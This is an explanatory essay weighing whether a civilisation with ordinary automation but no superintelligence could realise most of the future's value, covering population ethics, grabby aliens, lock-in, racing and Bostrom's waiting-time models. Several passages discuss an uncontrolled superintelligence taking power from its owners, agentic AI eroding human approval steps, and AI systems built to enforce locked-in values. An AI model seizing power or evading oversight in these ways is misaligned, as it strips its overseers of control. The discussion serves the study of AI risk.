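Most people aren't certain of any of these views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally between a view with no bounds on value, a view with bounds on both good and bad, and a view with a bound only on good. They suppose a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. The average is about 0.53, so this person should prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a gamble with a 50% chance of the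 best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

This average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If we always set the best future's value to 1, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

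For the example future, suppose the linear view and the bounded view with s at 0.001 are equally likely to be right. Averaging their two shares gives about 50%. Suppose instead that both views agree on the value of the first few happy lives, before the bounded view's curve begins to bend. The best feasible future is then worth a thousand times as much on the linear view as on the bounded one, and the combined share falls to 0.6%. The two views are still equally likely, but the linear view now determines nearly all of the result because it assigns so much more value to the best feasible future.

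Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every theory of value strongly favours the cautious option. If they instead scale the theories so that the value of outcomes typically varies by the same amount on each, the cautious option is only slightly better. If they compare the theories in pairs, by finding the kinds of choice on which each pair agrees, the ambitious option looks far better.

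They don't claim to know which method is right, but they think the most plausible ones give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures. That would count against ordinary automation. It would also let a theory dominate only because its numbers are bigger, and people adopt bounded views in large part to avoid that kind of reasoning.

### Averages and thresholds

The calculations so far assume that more good lives are better, at least until value levels off. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, describes several alternatives. One is the average view, on which only average wellbeing counts, so it makes no difference whether the civilisation has half of the resources or all of them. It does matter why the civilisation gets only 1% of the best value per unit of resources. If its lives are as good as the best but its computers use a hundred times as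 much energy to run them, it achieves 100% of the possible value. If it runs as many lives per joule as the best future but each is only 1% as good, it achieves 1%.

Variable-value theories resemble the total view (which adds up everyone's wellbeing) for small populations and the average view for large ones. A civilisation spread over half of the reachable universe would have an enormous population, so these theories would value it much as the average view does.

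On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. Suppose the best lives have a wellbeing of 10, ordinary happy lives have 3, and the critical level is 2. An ordinary life is then worth one eighth as much as the best life, instead of the three tenths it would be worth without a critical level. If the critical level is 4, every ordinary happy life makes the world worse, and filling more galaxies with such lives makes it worse still. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might also be worse than nothing on such a view.

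### If variety matters

On most of these theories, the best future would consist almost entirely of copies of whatever life produces the most wellbeing from the available resources. MacAskill finds this implausible. *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft that came out of his work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds with equally large populations. In "Variety", everyone has a very good life and hardly any two people are alike. In "Homogeneity", everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

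He thinks Variety is better, but two steps that seem harmless lead to the opposite conclusion. The first raises everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person, which makes nearly all of them better off and no one worse off. The second replaces them with copies of that person, which leaves every level of wellbeing the same. Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject at least one of these steps.

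MacAskill's alternative uses an imaginary map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and a better experience adds more light. Each spot has a fixed maximum brightness, so near-copies add less and less. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences minus that of its bad ones, which have their own map. Forethought illustrates this with a map of nine regions, each worth at most 1. A single kind of experience can light up at most six of them, so a world of copies always scores less than 6, while a varied world can get close to 9. In the full theory, each kind lights up only a tiny part of the map.

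This removes one of the main arguments against ordinary automation. A universe full of identical bliss machines would have only a tiny share of the achievable value, however efficient the machines were. A civilisation that never found the most efficient design but supported a billion different cultures might do much better.

A civilisation without superintelligence could realise only the kinds of experience that its minds can have. If nine tenths of the valuable kinds require superintelligent minds, and all kinds count equally, it could achieve at most 10% of the possible value. Digital minds with new senses and emotions could have more kinds of experience than biological people, without being any more intelligent. Nobody knows how many kinds would still require superintelligence.

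Resources may still matter too. MacAskill suggests that nearly filling the map would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. For illustration, he also supposes that getting halfway to the maximum for one kind takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. On these figures, bringing every kind halfway to its maximum would take about 10^60 experiences. Bostrom's lower bound of 10^54 digital life-years contains about 3 × 10^61 seconds. If each second counts as one experience, the best feasible future could fill most of the map. The example future, with 0.5% as much total wellbeing spread evenly over all kinds, would get about 14% of that value on the curve used for the nine regions. If each experience is instead a whole life of a hundred years, even the best feasible future has a hundred million times too few to bring every kind halfway. Value would then be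 almost proportional to total wellbeing, and the example future would again get about 0.5% of the best feasible future's value.

Critics object that nobody benefits from the variety. According to *The Reified Referent*, Elliott Thornley made this point and MacAskill answered that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what individuals experience. *The Reified Referent* argues that a pattern nobody may ever experience can't matter in itself, and that people who think it does have imagined an observer who enjoys it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter complained that your wellbeing would count for less if other people had already had the same kind. This complaint is fair but isn't specific to variety, because on any view with a ceiling, a happy life adds less when there are already many others.

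MacAskill thinks the most serious problem concerns terrible worlds. If the badness of suffering also levels off, then adding near-copies of the suffering in a world that already has enough of it would make that world hardly any worse. It could then be right to add any amount of such suffering to create one life barely worth living. If the badness doesn't level off, a tiny chance of an enormous amount of suffering could outweigh a nearly certain utopia. He argues that some problem of this kind affects every theory that ranks gambles by their expected value.

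### If only people who already exist count

If only people alive today count, it makes no difference whether the civilisation secures half of the reachable universe or all of it. The Milky Way alone has at least twelve stars for each of them, and eight billion people could never use a noticeable part of either amount. They can benefit only from advances that arrive while they are alive. On Bostrom's illustrative lifespans, without superintelligence they would get about 3% of the years they could have had with it. Ordinary medical research could raise that share, but only if it succeeded within their lifetimes.

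Some people hold the less strict view that a future is worse only if it is worse for somebody, including people not yet born. On this view, future people would rarely count as worse off for lacking superintelligence, because a civilisation with it would soon have an entirely different population from one without it. The people born without it would not have existed in the other civilisation, and they are no worse off than if they had never existed. The galaxies they failed to settle would therefore not count as a loss to anyone.

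Many who share this outlook also believe it is bad to create a miserable person, though not good to create a happy one. On their view, settling more of space cannot make the future better, but a mistake could make it much worse.

### If suffering counts for more

Suppose that one minute in ten thousand in the example future is torment, and that each such minute is as bad as a hundred thousand ordinary happy minutes are good. The torment then outweighs the happiness ten to one, and the future's score falls from 0.5% to about −4.5%. The self-replicating machines that look essential on a linear view would then make the future worse.

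On the strictest view, where no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, percentages don't make sense. The best feasible future is one with no suffering, and an empty universe would be as good as any other. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, from some suffering-focused or environmentalist perspectives, widespread settlement of other stars would be a catastrophe whoever controlled them, and the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe untouched.

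This doesn't automatically make ordinary automation better than superintelligence. A superintelligence might prevent suffering that people would overlook, or create far more suffering than people could. For someone who cares mainly about suffering, the worst outcomes matter more than how much value either civilisation achieves. Vinding writes in *Thoughts on AI pause* that even if pausing AI would be good and achievable, working to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering might do more good.

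### If the future should stay human

H.F., who asked why humanity couldn't settle for hundred-year lives without uploaded minds, seems to have wanted a future that people today would recognise. That preference can greatly change the example future's score. Suppose the civilisation gets only 1% of the value per unit because strange digital minds could use the energy far better than people do. Someone who thinks that only human lives matter wouldn't count that as a shortfall. On that view, if the civilisation's people live as well as people can, the value per unit is 100% and the future scores 50%, just enough to be mostly-great. If a superintelligence could make human lives twice as good, the score would fall to 25%.

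People may also value humanity as they value a language or a religion. They would want it to survive and flourish, but wouldn't need a billion copies of it. On that view, one healthy human civilisation might have most of the achievable value, so ordinary automation would be more than enough to secure it.

If human values are distinctively important, digital minds could even be a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill fear a future in which digital beings outvote people, and nearly everything worthwhile could then be lost. The narrow-machine future might be better than that one. But many conservative and religious people would worry about the narrow-machine future too, since technology can undermine traditional ways of life even without digital minds.

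It is unclear how long a future could stay recognisable. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long. Even without superintelligence or digital minds, people would have to stop their biology and cultures from drifting. If they succeeded, they might also preserve our mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a society that kept the characteristic values of the early 21st century could miss a vast amount of moral progress.

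The table gives the verdict of each theory on the example future, or on ordinary automation in general where the example doesn't settle it.

| Theory | Verdict on ordinary automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Loses nearly everything (0.5%) | It uses half of the resources, and uses them poorly |
| Bounded, low ceiling, bads subtracted first | Secures nearly everything | Value levels off long before resources run out |
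| Bounded, high ceiling | Loses nearly everything | Value is almost linear within humanity's reach |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Good only if almost nothing bad happens | Goods soon reach their ceiling, and bads then decide the total |
| Average wellbeing | Anywhere from 1% to 100% | Only the quality of lives counts |
| Critical level | Poor, or worse than nothing | Ordinary happy lives may barely pass the threshold, or fall below it |
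| Variety | Unknown, possibly good | Some valuable kinds of experience may need superintelligent minds |
| People who already exist | Poor unless medicine improves quickly | Distant galaxies do nothing for them |
| Suffering-focused | Possibly worse than nothing | More settlement can mean more suffering |
| Recognisably human future | Good, perhaps the best available | Strange and more efficient minds don't count as an improvement |

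## Would such a civilisation last, and would it stay without superintelligence?

The verdicts on the example future all assumed that its people never lost control of their resources. They could lose control to aliens, to a dictator of their own, or to a superintelligence that somebody built despite an agreement not to, or their civilisation could collapse from within.

### The case for expanding neighbours

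Soares, who gave odds of 4 to 1 that aliens or their AI would overpower a humanity without superintelligence, infers that aliens exist from how early humanity appeared. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, but the universe was only 13.8 billion years old when humanity appeared. If planets stayed free, most civilisations should arise far later than ours did. But if expanding civilisations soon take all the free planets, any civilisation that sees no sign of others must have arisen early. Soares thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away. Aliens who evolved a billion years before us are probably more than a billion light years away, because otherwise they would be here by now.

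Soares got many of these ideas from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, turned them into a model. They assume that life has to get through several "hard steps" before it can build a civilisation, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than its planet lasts. For a planet that stays habitable for a time T and needs n hard steps:

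chance of advanced life is proportional to T^n

Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate is that advanced life requires six hard steps, in which case a planet with twice as much time has 64 times the chance of producing it. Small stars can last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

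"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains why humanity appeared so early by positing "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The paper estimates the number of hard steps from Earth's history, and the rate at which grabby civilisations start by treating today as a typical starting date. A slowly expanding civilisation would appear as a huge disc in the sky, usually much larger than the Moon. One expanding at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after its light did, so few observers would see it before it reached them. Since we see no discs, the paper concludes that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

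In this model, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) rounds this to about a billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, these would fill a sphere with a radius of 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. Ships travelling at light speed could reach about 16 billion light years in every direction if no other civilisation stopped them, so even the larger sphere holds less than a thousandth of the reachable universe.

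Neighbours like these would also limit the best feasible future, so a slow civilisation would lose a smaller share of it. Without neighbours, ships that travel at 50% of light speed reach 2.8% as many galaxies as ships that travel at 99%. If neighbours on every side start when we do and travel at 99%, ships as fast as theirs would meet them halfway, while ships at 50% would get about a third of the way. The slower civilisation would then secure roughly 30% as much space as the faster one.

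On the other hand, humanity would lose more territory by starting late. Constant research effort might take 110 million years to achieve what effort growing at today's rate would achieve in 500 years. If neighbouring civilisations were a billion light years away and everybody travelled at nearly the speed of light, humanity would lose about 30% of its territory by starting 110 million years late. If they were half as far away, it would lose about half.

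### Perhaps nobody is coming

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that we could easily be alone. People usually estimate the number of civilisations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the chance that life starts on a suitable planet. Using a single best guess for each factor hides how little anyone knows. For the origin of life, the paper uses a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

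The average of their results is 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but the median is 0.32. A few very optimistic combinations of factors produce the high average, while many others leave the Galaxy empty. They first estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they account for the fact that nobody has seen aliens, the second figure rises to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations they use.

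The 85% figure seems more relevant here than the 39%. The 39% comes from listening to nearby stars, and the 85% from the fact that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy. That fact is strong evidence only if settling other stars is feasible, but aliens who couldn't reach other stars wouldn't threaten us anyway.

If humanity is alone in the observable universe, no aliens can overpower it. So even if humanity lost every encounter with aliens, its chance of keeping control would be between 39% and 85%, rather than the 20% Soares assumed. With his other estimates unchanged, the chance of Weak Utopia or better would rise from 18% to between 33% and 70%.

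However, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord don't account for humanity's early date, which is the main evidence for grabby aliens. How surprising that date is depends on the hard steps, which are disputed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that something like humans may have evolved more predictably than the model implies, and that changes in the environment may have determined when this could happen. If so, the case for a deadline set by aliens is weaker. But that wouldn't make us more likely to be alone, because it would also mean that intelligent life arises more easily.

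An empty sky might also be misleading. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without making changes large enough for us to see from another galaxy, and suggests looking for small artefacts as well as galaxies with missing starlight. Hanson and colleagues accept that alien territory might look only subtly different, and if so, we can't infer from the empty sky how fast aliens expand. Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) treats the highest practical expansion speed as unknown and works out how a survey of the sky should change our estimate of it.

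### Could people hold a border?

A civilisation could have neighbours without losing to them. Soares's claim that humans would lose does not come from Hanson and colleagues, who make no assumption about what happens when two civilisations meet and mention both fighting and peaceful borders.

By the time people and aliens met, both would probably have had hundreds of millions of years to develop their technology. If people can get close to the limits of physics in that time, the aliens' weapons wouldn't be much better than human ones. If people stop far short of those limits, as Bensinger expects, the aliens could have weapons that nobody on our side understands.

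Distance helps the defenders. Attackers who brake with fusion rockets can land only a small fraction of the mass they bring, while the defenders have a star's entire output and running factories. The defenders might also have plenty of warning. If aliens set out from a billion light years away at 99% of light speed, they would arrive ten million years after the first light from their departure.

Attackers who only wanted to destroy a target wouldn't need to slow down on arrival. A 500-tonne object at 99% of light speed carries about as much energy as 65 million megatons of TNT, which could devastate a planet. A swarm of a billion separate habitats would be much harder to destroy. People in a narrow-machine future who still lived mostly on planets would therefore be in more danger than digital people, who could keep copies of themselves around many stars.

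Superintelligent attackers would have their biggest advantage in the content of their messages. A message travels at the speed of light and takes almost no resources to send, and it could contain a persuasive argument or a design with a hidden purpose. A cautious civilisation could refuse to read anything from outside, but all of its colonies would have to do the same. Soares's point about working memory is most worrying for this kind of attack.

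For aliens to take over, they have to exist within range, want what we have and be able to take it. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance would be 34%. Soares's 80% would require about 93% for each. Nobody has good evidence about whether aliens would want what we have or be able to take it.

### Collapse and dictatorship

A civilisation could destroy itself long before it met any aliens. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. If that risk stayed the same every century, a civilisation that needed 200 years to found independent colonies would have a 93% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe until then, and one that needed 5,000 years would have an 18% chance. Delay could therefore lose most of the future's value even if slow researchers would eventually make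 every invention.

Colonies would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, a civilisation has to keep its average risk below about 1 in 100 million per century. A civilisation on a single planet could not count on that, but colonies around many stars could resettle any system that failed. The remaining danger would come from things that spread between colonies, such as self-replicating weapons, hostile software and bad ideas.

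Dictatorship is different because it can spread along with the settlers. If a free society has a 1% chance per century of becoming a dictatorship, and dictatorships last ten centuries on average, then in the long run it will be unfree about 9% of the time. If dictatorships never ended, the society would have a 63% chance of being one after 100 centuries, and would be practically certain to be one after 1,000.

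Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the heirs quarrelled, the army changed sides or foreigners invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove nearly all of these causes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) They think AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

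Storing the values is easy. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy of a million-bit document would then probably contain an error within a year. With five copies, and a yearly repair that sets each bit to the majority value, the chance that any error survives repair over a billion years is about 1%.

Interpreting the values is harder, because a document can't foresee every case. Human institutions drift partly because each generation reads the founding texts differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest leaving the interpretation to AI systems that understand what the founders wanted, and restarting them from a stored copy if their views begin to change. A digital copy of a founder could also answer questions. If the same kind of AI staffed the army and the police, there would be no human soldiers to mutiny.

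In *weak point in most important century lock in*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weak points of his argument that this might be the most important century in history. He described his discussion of it as hand-wavy and said it was supported only by some informal notes by Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled much of that gap. But nobody has tested an institution for a million years, and the designers of one meant to last that long would have to get it right the first time.

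Stable institutions can preserve good values as well as bad ones, and could keep slavery either illegal or legal for ever. Most of the argument requires only roughly human-level AI, so avoiding superintelligence wouldn't avoid the danger of preserving bad values. A future with digital minds could have immortal rulers and perfectly loyal officials. In a future with only narrow machines, rulers would still die and need human helpers. That would make it harder for tyrants to stay in power, but it would also make a good constitution harder to preserve.

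### Rivalry among the colonies

A civilisation could also lose its values without any dictator. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that natural selection might determine how colonists behave at the frontier. Colonies that spend more of their resources on launching ships and less on living well will reach most of the empty systems, and their descendants will tend to share their habits. After enough rounds of settlement, the people at the frontier could care about little except expanding.

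For example, suppose two groups leave the same galaxy at 80% and 90% of light speed. Over a billion light years, the faster group gets nearly 140 million years ahead and can settle any galaxy first, even if most of its colonies never expand further. Hanson and colleagues point out that species and cultures on Earth have also tended to spread into new territory whenever they could, and that coordination across such distances would be hard. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no central government could respond quickly to a colony that broke the rules.

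How much value the race to settle space would lose depends on what the settlers do when they run out of places to go. The race itself can use relatively little energy, since a few decades of the Sun's output would launch a heavy probe to every galaxy within reach at 80% of light speed. If the winners then settled down and lived well, they would have wasted almost nothing. Most of the value would be lost only if they kept using up their resources to get ahead, or if selection had removed their interest in anything else.

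Selection also needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. Self-replicating machines could carry several copies of their instructions and stop building if the copies differed, which would prevent accidental changes. Colonists could still change the instructions on purpose, so the founders would need to restrict what colonists can do, and to do so before the first ships leave. This takes much the same technology as lock-in. A civilisation that rules out all drift in its values also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

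### Proposals to stop short of superintelligence

A civilisation with automated factories and vast computing power could probably build superintelligence whenever it wanted. Some writers have proposed ways to get most of its benefits without building it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, separate systems each do a limited task with limited time and resources. One might design a bridge, a second check it for faults and a third estimate its cost. Other services would develop new services, so AI could improve very quickly without any single system having long-term plans of its own.

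Drexler's proposal wouldn't give up much, because its services would eventually cover every task, including those at which people are now best. It is hard to place in this comparison because a collection of services can't be superintelligent under Bostrom's 1998 definition, yet its abilities would go well beyond ordinary automation. If such a system could find the best use of a galaxy, a civilisation could do without a superintelligent agent, but people with modest tools might still not be enough.

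The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a stricter limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter "Engineering the future" classifies AI by three properties: autonomy, generality and capability. A bidding program for auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is very capable but narrow. Aguirre would allow systems with one of these properties and, with great care, systems with two, but he would forbid systems with all three. He wants developers of autonomous systems to state the probability of a failure and justify it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields.

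Aguirre thinks these tools could provide almost everything humanity wants. The world already has nuclear physicists, for instance, so it needs AI that helps them rather than replaces them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer, and calls this a real drawback. His answer to whether people could manage such powerful tools is "a clear...maybe". The tools could still help criminals make weapons, flood public debate with fake people, put many out of work and manipulate users.

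His claim is about what people want now, such as health and better science, and doesn't cover how much of the achievable value these tools would secure over billions of years. A civilisation could satisfy nearly every wish of the people alive in 2025 and still use its stars very inefficiently. He also leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence later, once someone can guarantee its safety.

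### Would rivalry erode the line?

The usual objection is that anyone who builds superintelligence gains an advantage over everyone who doesn't. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which act for themselves will tend to beat systems which only advise, because they don't have to wait for a person and can choose what to learn from. A company whose software asks for approval a hundred times a day will be tempted to reduce this to ten, and no single step like this looks like building superintelligence.

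Automated research makes it harder for a civilisation to stay without superintelligence, because AI can be used to improve AI. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the language models it runs on by only 1%, but 70 such savings, each building on the last, would halve it. A civilisation could forbid AI from working on AI, but it would give up some of its best tools. If it allowed this work, it would have to notice when the improvements had brought it too close to superintelligence.

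Aguirre answers that racing makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. He thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would take power from its owners, so a race between the United States and China would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first". If losing control would be ten times as bad for a country as winning would be good, it should race only if it is more than 91% sure of staying in control, at least if nobody else is racing. Even if most governments accepted this argument, a single optimist could still build superintelligence. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that its system is safe, the chance that at least one does is 40%.

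Companies have already felt this pressure. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, asked all laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers did so in response, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company that July. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change.

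This doesn't prove that developers can't hold back. They may stop a training run when they find a specific fault, particularly if carrying on could harm them too. But a company loses far less by pausing for a few weeks than by giving up its most valuable product for ever, so even a long record of short pauses would be weak evidence that a permanent ban could last.

Other technologies give mixed evidence on whether a civilisation would keep choosing not to build superintelligence. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and no one is known to have cloned a person since, but a cloned person would bring no military advantage and little profit. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, then secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Superintelligence would be far more tempting than human cloning or biological weapons.

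The ban would also have to last an extremely long time. If ten powers each had a 99% chance of keeping their promise for a decade, the chance that all ten did would be about 90%. Over a century it would fall to 37%, and over a thousand years to about 1 in 23,000. Settling other stars would make the ban harder to keep. With a billion inhabited systems, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a violation per system per year would mean about one violation every thousand years.

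Better computers would make violations harder to detect. Suppose the law forbids training runs of more than 10^27 operations. On H100 chips, a run of that size would use about 190 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which is hard to hide. With chips 240,000 times more efficient, it would use about 800 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in a month. The police would then have to inspect every computer, or manufacturers would have to build the limit into every chip.

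An institution that could enforce such a ban for a billion years would need nearly all the stability that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. It would have to outlast its founders, reach every colony and resist anyone who wanted to change it. AI at about the human level might make that possible, but a civilisation that had it would also be much closer to building superintelligence. A civilisation with only narrow machines would be further from building it, but would have to rely on mortal officials to enforce the ban.

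## Does it matter whether superintelligence is given up or only postponed?

A ban on superintelligence that lasts a century is easier to maintain than one that lasts a billion years. It also reduces the future's value far less, because a civilisation that waits and then builds superintelligence safely can still reach nearly all the stars it could have reached without the delay. If it never builds superintelligence, it permanently loses whatever ordinary automation can't provide.

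### What a delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses for every second that it delays settling space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed that it has 10^13 stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10^17. All the stars together could then support

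10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, a second of delay costs about 10^29 lives. With ten billion biological people around each star instead, it still costs more than ten trillion.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed, even though these figures seem to make speed the top priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the starting date by only years or decades. If a civilisation would otherwise use its stars for a billion years, starting ten million years late loses only 1% of the total. By his reasoning, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum wiki's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss from never expanding,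 or expanding badly, rather than from expanding late.

The starlight wasted during a delay is a small part of the loss, because the Sun turns only about one part in 14 trillion of its mass into light each year. The bigger permanent loss comes from galaxies moving out of reach. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year. Ships travelling at light speed could reach about 16 billion light years in every direction, and each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about three parts in 16 billion, or roughly one part in five billion. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, humanity loses about four a year.

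The table compares this loss with the chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation during the wait, for two levels of yearly risk.

| Length of wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Chance of catastrophe at 0.1% a year | Chance of catastrophe at one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

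Waiting would mean losing more territory if neighbours were expanding too. If they were a billion light years away, the yearly loss would be about 15 times Ord's figure, but a million-year delay would still forfeit only about 0.3% of the territory.

### The dangers of waiting

During a delay, the risk of catastrophe reduces the future's expected value much more than the loss of galaxies does, unless that risk is below about one in five billion a year. Nobody knows the true risk, but 0.1% a year is about three times the annual risk implied by Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics alone. At 0.1% a year, waiting a century is worthwhile only if it improves the odds of a good outcome by more than a tenth.

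We can work out when to stop waiting. Let d be the chance that launching superintelligence would end in disaster, r the rate at which safety research reduces d, and h the yearly risk from everything else. Another year of waiting gains about r × d and costs about h × (1 − d). These are equal when

d = h ÷ (h + r)

If other dangers add up to 0.1% a year and research reduces the risk from superintelligence by a tenth every year, it is best to wait until that risk falls to about 0.9%. If research reduces it by only a hundredth every year, it is best to launch at about 9%, because waiting longer would add more risk from other dangers than research would remove.

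Binder reached a similar result in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take. He also worried that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more risk. A new safety technique might then do harm, presumably because it could persuade someone to launch a system they would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

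### People who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and nearly everyone alive today would die during a pause of a century. These deaths make little difference to a sum over billions of years, but they matter a great deal to anyone who cares mainly about people who already exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that such a person would have to balance speed against safety, since advanced medicine might arrive too late to save them.

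His 2026 paper works out where that balance lies. The 97% limit described earlier applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%. When people can also choose to wait, Bostrom weighs the falling risk of a disastrous launch against the chance of dying first. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

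best wait = (1/r) × ln[d × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here d is the risk of a launch today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), and m₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400). If the answer is negative, they should launch at once.

The next table compares his results with the best wait for the long-run future, calculated using the previous section's rule and assuming a 0.1% annual risk from other dangers.

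| Risk of a launch today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for the long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 42 years |
| 20% | 1% | none | 79 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 170 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 217 years |

In the last row, people who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch superintelligence after 14 years, when it still had a 69% chance of killing them all. Someone who cared about the long-run future would wait another two centuries. But all the waits in the table are far shorter than the thousands or millions of years that Bostrom's 2003 argument might seem to allow, because other dangers would probably end civilisation first.

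Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions to the model. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. It drops to zero if life with superintelligence is also twice as good, and rises to 1.1 years if, in addition, each extra year of life matters less to people than the one before.

In a further version, safety research speeds up once developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test that system directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is then about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 16 months if it starts at 20% or 50%, and a little over six years if it starts at 80% or more. Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor,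 slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the technology quickly, then be ready to pause before using it fully.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out most of what people want. Many people care about future generations, and most would be appalled at risking everyone's life for a chance to live a thousand years. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

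A reader of Bostrom's paper calculated how much a little concern for future generations would change its results. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, life expectancy is highest, at 1,120 years, if superintelligence is launched after eight months. If people gave up a tenth of that life expectancy (leaving 1,008 years), they could wait 11 years. If they gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's main table. So even people who care mostly about themselves might accept a much longer pause.

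Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of a more complicated view of what matters, and that he wanted to examine that part separately. This is a reasonable approach, but it means his waiting times can't settle what humanity should do.

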